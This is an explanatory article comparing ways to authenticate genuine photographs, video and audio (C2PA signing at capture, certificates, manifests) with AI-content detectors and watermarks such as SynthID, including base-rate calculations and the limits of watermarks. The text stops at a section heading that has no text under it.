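# Authenticating genuine records instead of detecting fakes

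## Hashes, signatures, certificates and watermarks

Content authentication means establishing where a digital record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A record here is a photograph, video, sound recording, document or log entry offered as evidence that something happened. Generative AI has made convincing false records easy to produce. In response, some engineers build tools that recognise or label synthetic media, while others build cameras and software that attach a cryptographic signature to genuine records so that anyone can later check their origin. The signing approach uses techniques from the web, where browsers have long used certificates to check the identity of sites.

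A photograph from Iran shows why it matters to authenticate genuine records instead of detecting fakes. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When families buried the children some days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a picture of rows of small new graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. The picture was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) recount the episode in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* and observe that the confirmation came after the accusation and that the burden of proof fell on the bereaved.

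Finding no evidence that a photograph is fake does not show that it is genuine. In July 2026 the office of US senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph of him after a hospital stay, and social media users said that AI had generated parts of it or that it was old. Several forensics experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that they had found no evidence of AI generation. That finding is useful, but it would be the same for a sufficiently good fake, and it does not address the complaint that the picture was old.

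Newsrooms also make the opposite mistake. The German broadcaster DW has described how AI-made images of Iran reached editors through photo agencies, whose material German media are generally allowed to treat as authentic. DW has received an average of about 140,000 images a day in 2026. Nobody can examine each one, so editors mostly rely on who sent the picture. That is a judgement about provenance, meaning where a record came from and what people did to it on the way.

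### One signed file, from camera to reader

Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photograph that its camera app takes. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe how this works in detail in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. The phone uses the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group. Under that standard, a file carries a manifest, which is a signed set of statements about its origin and edits.

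The first component is a hash of the picture. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Its length is the same for any size of file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The C2PA standard uses ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. In its explainer, C2PA compares the file and its manifest to two puzzle pieces that fit together, with a negligible chance that any other piece would fit, by accident or by design. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the original one.

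A hash alone protects very little. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that whoever alters the file can compute a new hash and write it over the old one. One remedy is to put the hash where that person can't change it. People have printed hashes in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* since at least 1995, according to the journalism institute Poynter, and transparency logs, which are public append-only lists, serve a similar purpose online. The other remedy is a digital signature.

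A digital signature needs a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Two procedures then do the work:

- Sign(private key, data) produces a signature.
- Verify(public key, data, signature) returns "valid" or "invalid".

Someone who retouches the picture can recompute the hash, but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. The Pixel 10 generates that key inside a dedicated security chip, whose design makes the key very hard to extract.

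The signature covers the pixels indirectly. The phone hashes the picture and places that hash among the statements in the manifest. It then hashes the statements into a summary and signs the summary. If a pixel changes, the picture no longer matches its hash. If a statement changes, the statements no longer match the summary, and if the summary changes, the signature becomes invalid. Engineers call this arrangement tamper-evident, meaning that it does not prevent someone from altering the file but lets anyone who checks it afterwards detect the change.

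Anybody can generate a key pair, so someone checking a signature also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, issued by a certificate authority (CA), that a public key belongs to a named website, device or organisation. On the web, as C2PA explains, a CA checks that the applicant controls the domain name before issuing a certificate for the site.

Google acts as the CA for its own phones. Before issuing a certificate, it checks evidence from the phone's hardware that the device is genuine, that it booted a certified version of Android, that the app requesting the certificate is the registered camera app, and that the private key was generated inside the chip. The certificate doesn't identify the photographer. The phone uses each key and certificate for only one image, so nobody can link an anonymous picture to a public one through a shared key.

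A web browser or other checking software trusts a CA if the CA's own certificate, or that of a higher authority that certified it, is on a trust list, the list of authorities that the software accepts. Website and media certificates have the same format (X.509), but C2PA (2025) has set up a separate list for media because it considers vouching for the origin of media a different problem from vouching for websites. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, conforming products must sign with a certificate that traces back to an entry on the C2PA list, and conforming validators, the programs that check manifests, must consult that list. Keys, certificates, authorities and trust lists together make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

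When a reader's software opens the picture's manifest, a validator built to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification first checks the signature and the certificate behind it, then the individual statements, including the one that holds the hash of the picture. Certificates expire, and a photograph may matter for decades, so a signed time-stamp can show that the file and its manifest existed while the certificate was still valid. The time-stamp normally comes from a server, but the Pixel 10 has a protected clock, separate from the one the user can set, and can time-stamp a picture without a connection.

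### What a valid signature proves

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that if every check passes, the signer is on a trust list and the media has not changed since the manifest was created. It adds that the statements inside the manifest "are not necessarily accurate".

NIST compares a signature to a notary's work. A signature shows that the signer attested to certain information at a certain time. Whether the information was correct, and whether the signer checked it, depends on the signer's habits and on trust, not on the mathematics. For example, NIST's survey notes that a camera may sign an image that the camera's AI has already modified.

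Integrity, provenance and truth are separate properties of a record. Integrity means that the data has not changed since signing. Provenance is the record's history, including who or what made it. Truth is whether the scene was what people say it was. Cryptography can verify integrity almost completely. It supports a claim about provenance only as far as one trusts the signer and the certificate authority (CA), and it cannot show whether the claim about the scene is true.

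Each can fail while the others hold. Photo editors crop pictures, correct exposure and add captions, which changes the hash without making the picture less honest. Starling Lab tried out signing cameras with partners including Canon and Reuters. Its account of the work, *Authenticated Camera Capture*, treats such edits as a core difficulty, and the lab responded by recording every permitted edit as a new entry in the manifest. Conversely, a misleading video would pass every check described above if it were signed. For example, a video from Rafah in May 2025 showed people queuing and cheering at an aid site of the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Social media users called it AI-generated, but the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no signs of that. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the footage was real but the framing was deceptive, because the video suggested that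 Palestinians welcomed an operation that human rights organisations had condemned.

C2PA, which makes the standard, says that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of image generators, treats both credentials and watermarks as evidence about how a file was made, and says that the event and the caption still need independent corroboration.

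If the photographer's phone had signed the Minab picture, and every platform on the way had kept the manifest, any sceptic could have checked that a camera app on a genuine phone had produced the file and that nobody had altered it. That would have addressed the accusation people made, but it would not have shown who lay in the graves or how they died. Sceptics would also have had to trust a phone manufacturer and a certificate authority instead of Iran's foreign minister, which they would probably have found easier.

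### Who has to cooperate

Signing at capture is one of three main techniques, and they differ most in whose help they need.

A detector is software that estimates from a file's content alone whether the file is synthetic. An analyst can run it on any file without help from the photographer or the maker of the image generator.

A generator watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into the pixels, sound or words of its output so that software can later recognise the output as synthetic. The generator's maker has to add the watermark, and whoever runs the generator has to leave it enabled. NIST notes that anyone with access to the source code can disable most watermarking techniques.

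Capture attestation means signing a record inside the device that made it, at or near the moment of capture. Starling Lab calls the result a "birth certificate" for the image. The camera maker must build in the keys and protected hardware, and a certificate authority must be willing to certify them. The main attraction of this approach is that it works without the forger's cooperation, whereas a watermark depends on the people who produce synthetic media, and those who intend to deceive will look for a generator that adds no mark. Signing requires action only from people who want others to believe them, though they may not own a camera that can sign.

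### The trouble with unmarked records

Labelling fakes and signing genuine records both leave some items unmarked, and viewers can't be certain whether those items are genuine. But labelling fakes makes an unmarked item more likely to be genuine, while signing genuine records makes it more likely to be fake. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 photographs are synthetic and that no mark is ever false.

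| Scheme | Unmarked photographs | Synthetic ones among them | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No marks at all | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Generators mark 15 of the 20 synthetic ones | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Cameras sign 60 of the 80 genuine ones | 40 | 20 | 50% |

When generators mark their output, people find unmarked pictures more believable than before, including the five fakes that escaped marking. Lynch and Hanna cite research on this "implied truth effect", in which labeling only synthetic content leads people to wrongly assume that everything else is free of AI. The remaining fakes harm the viewers they deceive and anyone they depict.

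When cameras sign pictures, an unsigned picture becomes less believable, which harms the 20 honest photographers whose devices did not sign. On the base rate, their work was 80% likely to be genuine. That probability is now 50%, though the pictures haven't changed. The harm grows as cameras sign more of the genuine pictures. If they signed only 8 of the 80, about 22% of unsigned pictures would be synthetic, compared with 20% under no scheme.

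Gillmor and Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, worry about these photographers. They ask whether others will dismiss a video as untrusted when someone in a developing country or a poor American neighbourhood films abuses by the authorities on a device without the latest authentication features. C2PA says that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. But when its explainer asks whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", then says that the absence of credentials should not by itself decide the matter. That advice is right, but the arithmetic above suggests that a sensible viewer will find it harder to follow as signing spreads.

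Marks can also be wrong. A valid signature on a misleading picture harms viewers by giving them a reason to be less suspicious, whereas a detector that flags a genuine picture as synthetic harms the witness who took it.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects that it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. Young and colleagues also want to prioritise "certifying reality itself", but would keep watermarks for recovering lost manifests and detectors as a further defence. Alimardani and Rigot favour provenance at the point of capture, provided that the people recording are protected. Gillmor and Stanley doubt both signing and watermarking, and expect people to go on judging pictures by who presents them and why. They disagree about whether manufacturers can keep signing keys secret, whether authorities can withdraw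 trust after a theft, how many genuine records will ever carry a signature, and what viewers infer from a badge or its absence. Most of these questions also arise when an AI agent's overseer checks a log of what the agent did.

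## The case for finding fakes with detectors and watermarks

The main argument for detectors is that they can be run on unsigned files, which include almost every photograph, recording and document that exists today. Cameras that sign their images cannot help someone judge a phone video from 2019, or a picture that reached its viewers through a platform that discarded the manifest.

Watermarking needs cooperation from only the few companies that supply most generative AI. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that persuading a few major providers would put marks on a significant fraction of all synthetic content. Lawmakers can also require these companies to mark their output, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Photographers don't need a new camera or a certificate.

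A watermark can also survive some treatment that a manifest does not, such as a screenshot, because its signal is in the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system Google uses to mark its AI-generated pictures, points out that metadata often gets lost by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose.

People who favour watermarks tend to be sceptical of detectors. As Susser and colleagues explain, developers train generators to produce output that is statistically indistinguishable from human work. Detectors look for flaws in the imitation, and better generators leave fewer of them. With a watermark, the generator's maker deliberately adds a signal, so the checker knows what to look for. Gowal and colleagues consider detectors generally less reliable and expect detection to get harder as generators improve.

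### Detectors on test sets and on circulating files

Most detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic files. A detector gives each file a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software flags the file as synthetic. Two numbers describe its performance: the share of synthetic files it flags, and the share of genuine files it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on synthetic and genuine files, so random guessing would score about 50%.

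The best detectors score very well on established test sets. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image detector, PE-518, that averaged 95% balanced accuracy over eight earlier collections and reached 99.8% on one of them. But it scored 60.6% on pictures that had circulated online, mostly as evidence for claims about events, and flagged only 23% of the synthetic ones.

The new collection holds 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Automated searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts found the candidates. Human reviewers included an AI image only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as its creator's disclosure, the original photograph or a published investigation. They did not use a detector, which would have selected the fakes that detectors already recognise. However, the collection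 leans towards documented cases.

All ten conventional image detectors in the study did 5 to 36 percentage points worse on these pictures than on the earlier collections. Choosing a different threshold would not fix this, because the detectors also became worse at ranking synthetic pictures above genuine ones.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, averaging 73%. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79%. It recognised 60% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

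Some of that success came from knowledge of the world. The model Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. In other cases the models relied on a visible generator logo or the caption of the surrounding post. For 126 of the synthetic images, Yu and colleagues had both the file as it circulated and a version cropped to just the picture. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' success by almost 13 points on average, while the conventional detectors improved by 5. A moderator who sees the whole post can use the extra clues. But knowledge of events is least available when a picture supposedly shows something that happened that morning, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have encountered some of the test images before.

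Small edits were the hardest. In one case from China, someone used AI to delete two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edit. Yu and colleagues tested 20 such pairs, and for 17 of them most systems labelled both versions real. Combining detectors has limited benefit because they often miss the same pictures. On 222 of the 600 synthetic images, at least three quarters of the systems gave the wrong answer.

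The most useful evidence for video and sound comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Most came from social media or through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service used by journalists. The files included material in 52 languages.

Chandra and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On average, the AUC of open-source detectors fell from its earlier level by 50% on video, 48% on audio and 45% on images. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

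Commercial products did better. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labelling team could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy, since their own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of files. But besides examining the files, those labellers searched for original versions and read professional fact-checks. The comparison is therefore between software that examines a file and people who investigate where it came from.

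After further training on 60% of the collection, the video and audio detectors improved greatly on the remaining files, and the best open-source ones came close to the commercial products. Much of the deficit therefore came from outdated training data, and a company can reduce it by continuing to collect new fakes. The image detectors barely improved, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from. Even after retraining, accuracy was about 7% lower on non-English speech than on English speech.

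*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection sites that found a similar gap. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) attributes the decline to new generators and to the compression and resizing that files undergo as people share them.

Unaided people do poorly too. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort photographs from images made with the generator Midjourney, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, and practice helped little. They spent about seven seconds on each picture, and Pavão had chosen difficult ones, so the result applies better to people scrolling through a feed than to people studying an image carefully. Still, a detector that is right 80% of the time does considerably better than people who only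 glance at an image.

### When most files are genuine

How far to trust an alarm depends on both the detector's error rates and how common fakes are among the files it checks.

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1% are fake. Its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine images, so only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged images are fake.

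The same calculation works with error rates that Yu and colleagues measured on circulating pictures:

| Detector | Fakes caught, of 10,000 | Genuine images flagged, of 990,000 | Fakes among flagged images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example (95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (60%, 1.6%) | 6,000 | 15,500 | 28% |
| PE-518 (23%, 1.7%) | 2,300 | 17,000 | 12% |
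| FakeVLM, a specialist model (67%, 50%) | 6,650 | 490,000 | 1.3% |

In every row, most of the flagged images are genuine. At DW, which receives about 140,000 images a day, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag roughly 7,000 genuine images daily. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching additional fakes, because genuine images far outnumber fakes.

A detector's flag is more likely to be right when someone has already picked out the suspicious files. If half of the pictures a fact-checker examines are fake, the hypothetical detector's flags are right 95% of the time, and Gemini's measured rates give 97%, so the fact-checker can give a flag real weight.

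The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. With Gemini's rates, 29% of the pictures that passed the check would still be fake.

### How a text watermark works

Watermarks promise far fewer false alarms, and text shows why most clearly. The best-known scheme is one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. A language model writes by repeatedly giving every possible next word a score and then picking a word, usually one with a high score. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which can be parts of words.) The watermark changes the scores slightly:

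1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding word to seed a random-number generator.
2. It uses the random numbers to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and others. In the simplest version, half of all words are favoured.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of each favoured word, and the model picks its next word from the adjusted scores.
4. For the following word, it makes a new division and repeats the process.

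The favoured words change throughout the text, so a reader sees nothing odd. Someone with the key can recreate every division of the vocabulary into favoured and other words, then count how often the text used a favoured one. They need neither the language model nor the prompt.

A person writing without the key will hit favoured words about half the time, by luck. In 200 words that means about 100 hits, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. Now suppose that the checker counts 140. The test statistic is the distance from the expected number, measured in standard deviations:

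z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

The probability of reaching that score by luck is below one in 100 million. More generally, if a fraction g of words is favoured and the text has T words, then z = (hits − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

Watermarking avoids the worst of the base-rate problem because the watermark's maker chose the random divisions and knows how often an unmarked text will match them by chance. A detector's maker has to estimate the false-alarm rate from samples of genuine material, and the estimate can fail when the material changes.

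The test is weak on short texts. If 70% of the words in a 20-word message are favoured, as in the longer example, the checker counts 14 hits where 10 would be expected by chance, and z is only 1.8. About 6% of unmarked messages would have at least as many hits.

The mark also weakens when the model has few words to choose from. Computer code, as Susser and colleagues note, usually carries a weaker mark than a story, because the next symbol is often nearly forced. A larger bonus would strengthen the mark, but eventually the model would choose worse words. Some newer schemes avoid this trade-off by producing marked text that provably nobody without the key can distinguish from the model's ordinary output.

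### SynthID

SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video, has become the most widely shared system. The text version, published by the company's researchers in *Nature* in 2024, also uses a key and the preceding words to produce random numbers. The software draws several candidate words from the model's predictions and runs a knockout tournament between them, rather than adding a bonus. In each round, the key assigns random values to the candidates, and the one with the higher value goes through. The winner becomes the next word. A checker with the key recomputes the values for the finished text, and in marked text they are higher on average than chance would produce. Google's *SynthID Detector*, a 2025 announcement, states that the company has released the text system as open source, so any developer can build it into a model.

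Pictures need a different method. In the image system that Gowal and colleagues describe, one neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to a finished picture, and a second, the decoder, checks for them. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, Google can use it with any image generator. The watermark also carries a short message that helps Google tell its models and services apart.

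The engineers wanted a watermark that people can't see, that survives ordinary handling such as compression, and that holds a useful amount of information. Improving one of these qualities usually harms another. For example, a large visible stamp would survive handling and hold plenty of information, but people wouldn't want it on their pictures.

To compare watermarks fairly, Gowal and colleagues set each decoder to wrongly find a mark in 0.1% of unmarked images, then altered marked images in many ways and counted how many marks it missed. They reported that the SynthID version Google offers to partners beat the other methods on both picture quality and robustness. However, Google tested its own product, and the comparison averages results over ordinary alterations, not determined attempts to remove the mark.

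A false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes a large difference. Suppose only half of the 10,000 fakes in the earlier example carry a readable mark. The decoder finds those 5,000 and wrongly flags 990 genuine images, so 83% of flagged images are fake. It also misses 5,000 fakes, far more than the invented detector did. A platform that wants to label images automatically would probably prefer the decoder's errors to the detector's, though a platform trying to stop a particular fake might not.

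Use of SynthID has grown quickly. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues reported that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In May 2026, Google's figure was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, 2026). By October, the total had passed 180 billion items (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). These are Google's own counts of marked output, and they don't measure how much of the synthetic material in circulation still carries a readable mark.

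Several of Google's competitors have adopted SynthID. The chip company NVIDIA began using it in 2025, starting with videos from its Cosmos model. The European Broadcasting Union reports that OpenAI now embeds it in material from ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex. In June 2026 the voice-generation company ElevenLabs adopted it for audio (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*).

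On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID checking site to everyone. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Apple (2026) announced in September that a software update later in the year would add SynthID to most images edited with its AI tools, depending on the edit.

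Fact-checkers already use such marks. One picture in the collection by Yu and colleagues looks like an ordinary photograph of someone arriving at a hospital. A published investigation reported an invisible watermark in it, which supported the original post's disclosure that AI had enhanced the image. In such cases, a watermark can provide evidence that viewers and detectors may miss.

### Missing, removed and false marks

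A checking site can only find watermarks that someone added, and some providers won't add any. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, therefore warns that Google's site can't catch every AI fake. A result of "no watermark found" could come from a genuine photograph, an old one, a fake from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or a fake that has lost its watermark.

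Someone may also remove a watermark deliberately. The EBU notes that internet users have built tools that supposedly strip SynthID. Young and colleagues consider text watermarks especially vulnerable, because paraphrasing weakens every known one.

There is also a theoretical limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues define a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

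- The attacker can judge whether a given output is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good responses.

The result holds even if the attacker knows neither the secret key nor which scheme the generator uses, and the attacker's model can be less capable than the one that produced the output. Zhang and colleagues expect the result's two assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves. They tested the attack on three published text schemes, including the one with favoured words, and removed the marks with only minor loss of quality.

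The theorem covers only what a determined attacker can eventually do, and leaves open how much time and money each removal takes. The attacker must also accept a different good response. A student who needs an essay on a set topic will accept many versions. A forger who needs a picture of particular people in a particular place has less freedom, so the theorem's second assumption may be harder to satisfy.

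Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. This is reasonable if most people who share synthetic pictures never try to remove the watermark. But it offers little protection against a government or a well-funded campaign, which can pay to have the watermark removed or use a generator that doesn't add one.

False marks may do more harm than missing ones. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material appear synthetic or synthetic material appear authentic. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine atrocity photograph could circulate a copy with a generator's watermark added. The Iranian opposition accounts that called the Minab picture AI-generated could only assert it, but with a falsely watermarked copy they could have cited a result from an official checking site.

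The risk depends partly on who holds the key. In most current schemes, as Susser and colleagues explain, the same key adds and detects the mark, so anyone with a working detector could also produce false marks. Researchers are trying to separate the two functions, but theoretical results suggest that a watermark everyone can check independently is unlikely to be very robust. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key that verifies a signature can't create one.

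Companies therefore keep the detector on their own servers and let the public submit files. This protects the key, but the detector's answers can help an attacker learn what it responds to. Young and colleagues recommend further safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens a detector to the public. Google's public site gives journalists and ordinary users a tool they need, but it probably also makes the watermark somewhat easier to attack.

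A mark can also mislead without any attack. SynthID shows that AI created or edited a file, and Apple plans to mark edited photographs. A picture of a real event could carry the mark because the photographer used an AI tool to remove a distracting object. When Meta began to label AI content on its platforms, users complained that the labels made retouched photographs seem entirely AI-generated, and the company changed its policy.

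### Measuring how much is synthetic

Susser and colleagues accept most of these objections. They consider watermarks a poor way to settle whether a particular item is synthetic, because the evidence is statistical and few institutions know how to interpret it. They propose using watermarks to measure how much synthetic material a platform, university or publisher receives. They compare this to the way epidemiologists test a town's wastewater to follow a disease without examining each resident.

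A watermark that is too faint to identify in one document can be obvious across many. Suppose users reword 50 AI-written texts of 200 words each until only 55% of the words are ones the watermark favours. A single text then has 110 favoured words, where 100 would be expected by chance, and its z-score of 1.4 is too low to show that it is watermarked. Together the texts have 5,500 favoured words out of 10,000, where 5,000 would be expected by chance with a standard deviation of 50, so the combined z-score is 10.

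Even a test that is usually wrong about individual alarms can give the right total. In the base-rate example, the detector flagged 5.9% of all images, and 84% of those alarms were false. An analyst who knows its error rates can still recover the true share of fakes:

share of fakes = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%

The calculation depends on accurate error rates. If the detector's false-alarm rate were actually 6% but the analyst assumed 5%, the estimate would be 2.1%, more than twice the true figure. Detectors are vulnerable to this mistake because their error rates change on new material. A watermark's false-alarm rate follows largely from its design, so watermarks are better suited to this kind of estimate.

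Susser and colleagues consider how a music-streaming service could measure the share of synthetic recordings in each genre and adjust its recommendations or payments. Edited recordings tend to carry weak watermarks, which would be poor grounds for removing a particular song but would still show up in the totals.

The second use is in scientific publishing. A large preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer-science surveys and position papers after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its moderators. It based that decision on a rough assessment of the growth in synthetic papers, and counting watermarked submissions could have given it a figure.

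People also have less reason to remove watermarks that are used only for counting. A student who could be punished for a marked essay has a reason to remove the mark, but gains nothing by removing it if the university only wants to know how much coursework is AI-written so that it can redesign its exams. Any one person can probably defeat a watermark, but Susser and colleagues think that doing so at scale would be complicated even for skilled attackers.

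The method needs a representative sample of what people post, and usually only the platform has one. Some platforms will want the count for their own purposes, while others may prefer not to know it or not to publish it. The count is also a minimum, because it misses content from generators that don't mark their output and content whose marks people have removed.

That omission matters most for fabricated evidence. A forger who wants people to believe a picture still has a reason to remove its mark, whatever the platform does with its totals. Deceptive pictures are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the count, while advertisements, jokes and illustrations make up much of it. A total also can't settle an argument about a single photograph. If a platform had published the share of synthetic images in its feed on the day of the Minab funerals, that figure would not have helped the families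 show that their picture was real.

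## The case for signing genuine records at capture

A signature could have helped the Minab families because someone on their side could have supplied it. If the photographer had used a signing camera, they could have given any fact-checker the signed original, even if every copy online had lost its manifest.

Better image generators don't make that check less reliable, because it doesn't rely on finding flaws in the picture, as a detector does. Someone with a perfect fake still needs either the private key or a picture whose hash matches one that a camera has already signed. With SHA-256, a random picture has a one in 2^256 chance of matching a given hash, or about one in 10^77. Advances in code-breaking could still weaken signatures.

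Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a similar reason at the end of 2025 for wanting to fingerprint real media. He expected platforms to get worse at recognising AI content as it became more realistic, and suggested that camera makers sign pictures at capture.

Camera makers don't need to know anything about the fakes in circulation to sign pictures at capture. A newsroom could then check every incoming picture for a signature automatically. Most pictures would have no signature today, but the software would not wrongly label them fake.

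A valid signature can also be much stronger evidence than a detector's silence. The strength of any such evidence depends on how much more often it occurs with genuine pictures than with fakes:

odds of genuine after the check = odds before × (share of genuine pictures with this result / share of fakes with this result)

Suppose a sceptic initially thinks a disputed picture is as likely to be fake as genuine. The first row below uses the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures for signatures are invented.

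| Result of the check | Genuine pictures with this result | Fakes with this result | Chance that the picture is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector raises no alarm | 98.4% | 40% | 71% |
| Valid signature, few cameras sign | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Valid signature, many cameras sign | 30% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Valid signature, few cameras sign, more fakes have one | 3% | 1% | 75% |

A witness whose camera signs its recordings would therefore benefit even if few other cameras signed theirs. But most of the advantage disappears if one fake in 100 carries a valid signature. How easily a forger can get a valid signature depends partly on where in the camera the signing happens.

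### Origins in human rights work

Human rights groups asked for this kind of camera long before generative AI. About fifteen years ago, people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false. WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, and the Guardian Project, which develops privacy and security apps, began building their own tools for trustworthy capture. Those tools became the app ProofMode. Gregory (2026), who took part in this work at WITNESS, recounts the history in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*

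The two groups also argued that every camera should have a "Proof Mode" or "Eyewitness Mode" so that people could show what was real when others denied it. They talked to many of the large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016 or 2017, but Gregory thinks they were too early.

The original purpose was thus to protect true records from false accusations. Starling Lab uses the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain when they can dismiss authentic evidence as a deepfake. Generative AI increases that advantage because the accusation is now plausible for almost any picture.

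An app only helps people who installed it before they needed it, and professional photographers mostly use dedicated cameras. Some early systems paired the camera with a smartphone, but Starling Lab found that Wi-Fi failures, drained batteries and the complexity of using several devices made these systems difficult to use in conflict zones. In its prototype with Canon and Reuters, the camera's own firmware hashed the pixels together with the metadata, signed the hash with a private key unique to that camera, and added the signature to the JPEG file.

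### How a manifest survives an edit

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a funeral with a camera that follows the C2PA standard, and a newspaper crops it.

The camera builds and signs its manifest the same way the Pixel 10 does. C2PA calls the statements in the manifest assertions and the signed summary of them the claim. Besides the picture's hash, the assertions can record that a camera took the picture, which model it was and when. The hash excludes the space reserved for the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

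The cropped picture no longer matches the hash in the camera's manifest, so the editing program keeps that manifest and adds a new one:

| | Camera's manifest | Editing program's manifest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the picture | Original | Cropped version |
| Recorded action | Created by a camera | Opened and cropped |
| Earlier history | None | Cites the camera's manifest and includes its hash |
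| Signer | Camera | Editing program |

The editing program can also remove an assertion from the camera's manifest, such as the photographer's location. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* allows the new claim to list such removals, so a reader can tell that something is missing without learning what it was. The format also separates assertions that the signing software created from those it gathered elsewhere, such as a typed caption.

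A reader's validator first checks the most recent manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest, against the cropped picture. It then follows the citation to the camera's manifest and verifies that manifest's signature too.

However, the reader can't check the camera's hash, because the file no longer contains the uncropped picture. According to C2PA's security guidance, only the active manifest has a hash that a validator can check against the file. The reader therefore has to trust the editing program's statement that it started from the camera's picture and only cropped it. In a dispute, the newspaper can produce the signed original if it kept a copy.

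Each additional program in the chain is another signer to trust, so C2PA also assesses products. For a camera or software to count as conforming, its maker must describe how the product generates and stores its keys and how it resists misuse. C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. Each product that signs files also receives an assurance level, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines as the level of confidence that the claims it signs "reflect its intended behavior".

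The C2PA conformance program currently has two levels. SSL.com, which sells certificates, explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that level 1 has more flexible requirements and level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones. Google said in 2025 that the Pixel 10's camera app had reached level 2. The level rates the product that signs the picture, so it would help a reader judge how likely it is that someone had tampered with the signing, but a level 2 camera can still take a misleading picture.

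### Signing after the camera has processed the picture

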